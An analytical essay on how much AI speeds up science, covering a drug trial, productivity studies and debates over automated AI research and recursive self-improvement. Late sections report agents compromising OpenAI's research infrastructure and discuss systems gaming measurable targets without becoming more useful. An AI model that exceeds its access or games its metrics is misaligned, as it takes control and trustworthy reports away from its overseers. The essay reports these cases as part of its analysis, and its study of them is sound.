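| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI can speed up only a small fraction f of a project, a better model hardly helps. Making 60% of a project 10 times faster saves more time than making 30% of it instant. To fit 100 years of progress into one, as Altman suggested in December, AI would have to speed up more than 99% of the work. A ten-year project could then include at most about five weeks of anything AI doesn't speed up.

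f varies widely between fields. It is close to 1 for proving theorems and probably high in theoretical physics, until someone has to test the theory. AI research is a special case because much of it is code, but the experiments can be very expensive. In medicine, f can be low even when AI does its part extremely well.

### A drug found quickly and tested slowly

Outside mathematics and computing, one of the closest things to a discovery that AI made largely by itself is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used its software to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and to help design a molecule that blocks it. *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the drug's early trial, describes the target and the design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence". People still had to make the molecule and test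 it. Insilico built its software for drug discovery, so rentosertib shows what AI can do in medicine, but it doesn't show that skill in mathematics carries over to medicine.

Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's record times for developing a drug candidate from scratch are 9 to 18 months, but that afterward "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval, is conventional. About 50 sites will randomly assign 320 patients to the drug or a placebo and treat them for 52 weeks.

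Insilico dosed the first patient on 9 September 2026, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The company plans to enroll the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and get approval in September 2030. Recruitment alone will take over two years, with each site enrolling about one patient every four months.

If finding the candidate took 18 months, testing and approval will take a little over nine years. If conventional methods would have needed four years to find it, AI shortens the whole project from about 13 years to 11, making it 1.2 times as fast. Those four years are about 30% of the conventional total, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Even if Insilico had found the drug instantly, the project would have been only 1.4 times as fast.

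The drug may still fail. In a smaller trial, patients on the 60 mg daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That is encouraging, but researchers won't know until the end of 2029 whether the benefit holds up in more patients over a full year. By then, checking this discovery will have taken about nine years, while experts checked the unit distance proof in days.

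AI could help medicine by choosing drug candidates that are more likely to work, which the formula leaves out. If two in ten candidates passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. A single drug that hasn't finished its trials can't show whether this is happening.

### Fewer experiments, or different ones

Automated laboratories could raise f by speeding up the experiments themselves, especially when manual work causes the delay. If a round of an experiment takes one day of pipetting and six days of waiting for cells to grow, a robot can shorten only the pipetting. It can also run hundreds of versions side by side, which is very useful unless each experiment depends on the result of the last.

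Choosing experiments better may matter more than speeding up the rest of the work. If AI makes 30% of a project 100 times faster and experiments fill the other 70%, the whole project goes 1.4 times as fast. If good predictions also let researchers skip half of those experiments, it goes 2.8 times as fast. University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* similarly argues that breakthroughs will need AI that expands "sensory and experimental capacity", not just reasoning. Requarth is more sceptical in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, where he quotes a comparison of adding AI to science with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

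AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which are slow to work out in the laboratory, so it is a good test of whether predictions replace experiments. So far, they mostly haven't replaced them. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that researchers still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, using the predictions to help.

But AlphaFold did change which proteins people study. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early-stage drug development was turning to these proteins. The formula leaves out this kind of change because it covers only faster work on the same projects. If AI makes a neglected problem feasible, the gain could be much larger than any speed-up of existing work.

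But AI can also push scientists towards crowded subjects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers. These were published from 1980 to 2025 and covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World. According to the University of Chicago, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations as those who didn't. Yet AI use was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with each other's work.

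The difference may be because AlphaFold made predictions for obscure proteins as well as famous ones, while many AI methods need a lot of existing data and so draw scientists to topics that already have it. The factor of 3.02 also comes from comparing different people. Scientists with more money, students and data may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot, so the figure doesn't show that AI would triple a given scientist's output.

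### Do scientists who use AI produce more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) is a more careful attempt to measure the effect on output that follows the same researchers over time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues ran a detector for AI-written text on the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. After their first AI-assisted abstract, researchers' output was 36% higher on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (social science).

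Much of that increase may come from how they dated the start of AI use. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that the month before a researcher's first flagged paper can't contain any flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to have no flagged ones, so the comparison starts from an unusually quiet month. If a useless detector flags 30% of papers at random, the month before the first flag has 30% fewer papers than normal on average in their model, so a return to normal looks like a 43% rise.

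They then repeated the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI. When they flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", output appeared to rise by about 45%, slightly more than the 43% they got with an AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) that the problem is real but doesn't explain the whole increase. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023 and compared output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17 to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. A more conservative comparison, which included future AI users in the control group, found a rise of about 7%.

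The original 36% is therefore probably much too high for arXiv, and a figure between 7 and 25% is more believable. Even that is a correlation, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that nobody has yet established how much of the relationship is causal.

More papers also don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Polished prose used to be a rough sign that a paper's authors had taken care. Editors can no longer rely on it, so they must do more work on each paper just as the number of papers is rising.

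Wang and colleagues ran the study with the strongest design, a randomised experiment on 31,020 arXiv preprints in 150 fields. They emailed authors AI-generated feedback on about half of the preprints and sent nothing about the rest. Over the next month, the preprints that got feedback had 12.55% more revisions than those that didn't. Because authors rarely revise a preprint in any given month, this was only one extra revision for every 200 preprints. The increase was about 20% for preprints whose authors were all based outside English-speaking countries.

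Random assignment means the feedback, or at least the email, very likely caused those revisions. But a single unexpected email, which many authors may never have opened, is a weak test of AI, and revising a paper is not the same as making a discovery.

The preprint data and the experiment both date from 2024 or earlier, so neither involved anything like the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture. Researchers' habits can change quickly once models become good enough. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the share of mathematics preprints that disclosed substantive use of AI rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in August. The older studies therefore can't rule out a large effect in biology or physics now, but they don't provide evidence for one.

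### Why productivity figures are slow to respond

If AI sped up science as a whole, economies should eventually produce more from the same workers and equipment. In November 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman wrote that the signs of higher productivity from AI were "debatable and not large" (Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*).

He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending, and the estimate would be the same if the data centres had produced nothing useful, so it is not evidence about whether AI speeds up research.

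US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown fairly fast. Furman, interviewed by Feng in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), put average growth at 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. That is roughly 14% in total by mid-2026, of which he thought AI might account for half a percentage point. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI.

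Total factor productivity is a better guide to the effect of new knowledge. It measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, so it doesn't rise just because workers have more machines. Fortune (2026) reported in May that total factor productivity had barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after an adjustment for how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

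Comparisons between industries are also inconclusive. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the think tank EIG (2026), found that productivity growth picked up more in sectors that had adopted more AI, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance, largely because of the retail sector.

Altman attributes the slow response to habit. In the August interview where he admitted to misjudging the software industry, he said that "the economy just has so much inertia" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", Gizmodo reported. He compared it to people who kept going to Blockbuster's video shops after Netflix began posting DVDs to their homes. He also said that AI's lack of information about his work now limited him more than its level of intelligence, according to Huxiu. The same problem could arise in a laboratory, where a model may have access to the published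 literature but not to the failed experiments in a colleague's notebook.

New technology can lower productivity at first. Furman told Feng that some firms had become less productive because they were paying people to work out how to use AI and had not yet benefited from it. He said most firms had not really started, while perhaps 10% were already seeing large gains. Economists call this dip before a rise a J-curve. The gains from electric motors were also delayed. According to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), factories had been built around one large engine that drove every machine through belts, and electricity could transform them only once their owners were willing to redesign them.

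The figures also miss some gains. RAND notes that GDP largely overlooks free digital services and can understate improvements in quality. National accounts also value much research at its cost, so if a proof that used to take a million dollars of salaries now takes $10,000 of computing, the accounts may record less research.

For these reasons, weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence against a recent acceleration in science. But a long delay isn't evidence for an acceleration either, because the figures would look much the same whether or not science had sped up.

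Some economists think that the gains have already begun. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Erik Brynjolfsson's co-authors, discusses Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Brynjolfsson is ahead on Furman's figure of 2.1%. But the bet covers growth from any cause, and it ends about nine months before Insilico hopes to have rentosertib approved.

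## Does it show that AI can automate AI research?

Much of AI research is code, which a machine can write and run by itself, while a drug trial has to wait for patients. This is a reason to expect AI to speed up AI research more than medicine. If AI systems did enough of this research, they could design their own successors, which would do the next round better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it is the most ambitious conclusion anyone has drawn from the unit distance result.

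### MIRI's argument

MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the case in a single page of text:

1. OpenAI's general-purpose model shows that AI can now perform long, novel chains of reasoning on difficult problems.
2. AI agents still do best where people can easily check the output, as in mathematics and cybersecurity.
3. AI research also has many outputs that are easy to check.
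4. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already take advantage of this, and senior ones say they make only the high-level decisions.
5. Both companies intend to use AI to improve future models with minimal human oversight, and they cite competition with rivals as the reason for urgency.
6. Many leading experts warn that this race ends in human extinction, and policymakers and researchers are calling for international restrictions.

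The proof is good evidence that AI can sustain long chains of reasoning, and it fits the pattern that AI does best on questions with checkable answers. Whether AI could do as well at AI research depends on how much of that research is also checkable. Some of it clearly is, since researchers can test whether a program works and measure whether a change makes training faster. But MIRI claims only that "many" outputs of AI research are checkable, which could be true even if they made up a small part of what researchers do.

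MIRI relies on the companies themselves for the claim that they already work this way. Its endnote cites a World Economic Forum livestream, OpenAI's launch page for a coding model, and Altman's October 2025 post, which was about goals. The warning about extinction cites a statement that experts signed in 2023, so it doesn't depend on the proof.

MIRI and OpenAI drew nearly the same factual conclusion. OpenAI had named AI research as the most important case without explaining why, and MIRI's point about checking gives a reason. But they disagree about what to do. MIRI wants governments to restrict the technology, while Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher their first goal. Both men also favour an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", so the two sides disagree partly about whether that time has come. The disproof can't settle the disagreement,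 because it isn't evidence about whether people could control a system that improves itself.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made a fuller argument that what happened in mathematics will happen in AI research. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

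The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel accepts that these successes have mostly been on well-defined problems. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics.

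But Patel thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory was worth far more to them than knowing how many unit distances n dots can have. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they don't need a theory of why it works. So he thinks working through a long list of conjectures is a poor way to do mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable.

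He mentions the unit distance result in his essay only as an example of a question that matters little in itself. He thinks AI solves such problems by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that this approach will carry over. Thomas Bloom gave much the same explanation of how the model found its counterexample.

Patel's main historical example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Others had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. This argument relies on hindsight, as does Melanie Matchett Wood's belief that the right experts could quickly have found the unit distance counterexample. In 2015 there were many ideas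 to combine, and it was much harder to tell which combination would still work in a far larger model.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His forecast needs AI to become very good only at AI research. That research would then produce the other abilities, with as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

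### Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such rapid progress is possible but unlikely to come soon. On 27 November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

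Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is compatible with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, because half the probability falls before the median. He still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company's stock of chips and supply of real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI uses them so efficiently that progress keeps accelerating. Ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this scenario is too weak to make it likely.

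The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it takes four and a half months, and the one after that takes less than three and a half. If the pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into two years. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes seven and a half months, the third takes more than nine, and progress slows down.

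The unit distance proof does not provide an estimate of either number. The harder theorems proved in the autumn don't either, because proving one did not make the model any better at proving the next.

### Where AI research differs from proving theorems

AI research needs expensive experiments. OpenAI could try thousands of mathematical problems in October because an average result cost an estimated $1,000 or less in computing. Patel spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on computing for a single study of why models have improved at predicting text. An experiment on a full-sized model would cost much more.

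Economists often describe this kind of limit with a formula in which two inputs combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI multiplies research labour by 10 and computing power stays the same, software progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast. With a thousand times as much labour, it would be about 45 times as fast. Unlike the bottleneck formula for drug development, this formula has no ceiling, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. That is a strong assumption, and Erdil's view is easier to defend without it.

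Results in AI research are also noisy, so experiments may need to be repeated, whereas a valid proof does not. Suppose a change to the training method really improves a test score by half a point, but scores vary by about one point from one run to the next. A researcher would need about 32 runs with the change and 32 without it to be reasonably confident that the improvement is real.

Even a clear result in a small experiment may not hold for a large model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor did alone, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of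 computing.

This is a closer test of automated AI research than the unit distance proof, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. As with the proof, people chose the problem and decided what would count as success. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, while the theorem holds however large the arrangement of points has to be.

People also still choose the direction of AI research. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in the judgement needed to set goals, but some progress on smaller decisions. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the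 time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because the researcher had chosen badly in every example.

Anthropic argues that this gap may not matter much, because ideas like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between is incremental. That is close to Patel's view. But when each experiment is expensive, deciding which increments to try is a large part of the job.

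Finally, a measurable target can mislead. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is exactly what mathematicians want, but a test score in AI research usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as how useful a model is. A system may find ways to raise the score without becoming more useful. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, made this objection on X, writing that turning fuzzy concepts into targets that a system can't game is "most of the game of making AGI".

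Patel replied that good targets already exist, such as a model's error in predicting text kept out of its training, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that real advances tend to improve many measures at once. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. Checking many measures is a sensible guard against gaming, because it is hard to raise many unrelated scores by accident. But it makes each experiment slower and more expensive to judge, and it helps little with qualities that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model will stay honest when it is much more capable.

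An agent that runs experiments can do more damage than a failed proof, which only wastes a mathematician's time. If the agent has access to a company's systems, it can hold up the whole company's research. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

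### Code, tasks and research speed

These differences are reasons to give measurements of AI research more weight than any theorem. The main measurements from 2026 come from Anthropic, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The figures vary widely because they measure different things.

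| What it measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | 8 times as much per engineer per day in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Use of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August | OpenAI |
| One fixed task, making training code run faster | About 52 times faster in April 2026, up from 3 times in May 2025 | Anthropic |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Anthropic |
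| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Over 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, quoted by Patel |
| Staff's own estimate of their output | About 4 times as much with AI in March 2026 | Anthropic |
| Overall rate at which models improve | About twice as fast as before October 2025 | METR |

The amount of code is the least informative of these. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. If AI made coding instant, the researcher could do at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. A reader made this point in a comment on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about what the figure implies. An eightfold increase therefore means either that AI also sped up the other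 work or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

Anthropic's examples of such extra work include long-postponed repairs and tools for exploring data. More code also needs more checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the new constraint at Anthropic.

Agent use measures effort, not how much research gets done. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 each. At the prices outside customers pay, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million over a 250-day working year. A company wouldn't spend that much without expecting something in return. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power too.

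Success on tasks is better evidence about automation. The most impressive figure is for the training code, because a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it even 4 times faster. Speeding up that code is also the task most like proving a theorem, because the goal is fixed in advance and a computer can check the result. The 76% success rate for open-ended tasks covers messier work, but a copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

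Staff estimates come closer to the quantity that matters, but people are poor judges of it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

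Controlled studies have had trouble keeping up with the models. METR (2026) found that AI tools made software developers take 19% longer to finish tasks in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By February 2026 it thought developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but it called its new data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

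On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure in public models. METR had already said that one Anthropic model could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of its existing tests.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the target Altman set for that month. It said that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

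The claim is plausible on that definition, though nobody outside OpenAI has tested it. Success rates on researchers' tasks rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But the intern still needs a lot of supervision. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

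The company also warned that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its figures for code, experiments and tasks, because the work hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. It said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is closer to Altman's original goal than to the cautious wording it used in June. In the same post, it said it did not yet know how to reach full, aligned recursive self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety would keep pace.

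### How much faster is Anthropic?

METR's assessment is the best available evidence on overall speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

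The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

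Even this index measures progress on tasks with clear answers. An AI could raise it by speeding up the parts of research that benchmarks capture, without an equal gain in harder work. Lorica (2026) gives the same caution in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The estimate still surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models could reflect a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

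Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version of the report, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

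METR's findings bear on AI research far more directly than the unit distance proof does, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help competitors.

AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain than the size of the speed-up. METR guessed about 80%. If the pace doubled, that would mean the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

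In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to how much more productive researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and only methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, labour must become nine times as productive for this to happen, because the square root of nine is three.

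Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the gain in labour productivity at four to nine times, then raised it to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but METR has found such self-reports unreliable, so they give Cotra's estimate only limited support. The estimate also depends heavily on the overall speed-up assumed. With the other assumptions unchanged, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times requires labour to be only about 2.6 times as productive, while a speed-up of 3 times requires it to be 25 times as productive.

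Tadepalli questions the 80% figure. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Once Tadepalli counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

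AI may still have caused that purchase indirectly, by making each experiment more worthwhile. But forecasts depend heavily on whether the acceleration came from better models or more chips. A company can copy a better model onto the chips it already has, while more experiments require more chips, which take money, factories and electricity. If the extra chips explain most of the acceleration, there is weaker evidence for the software-only loop that Erdil doubts, and limits on computing power for research would slow the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.
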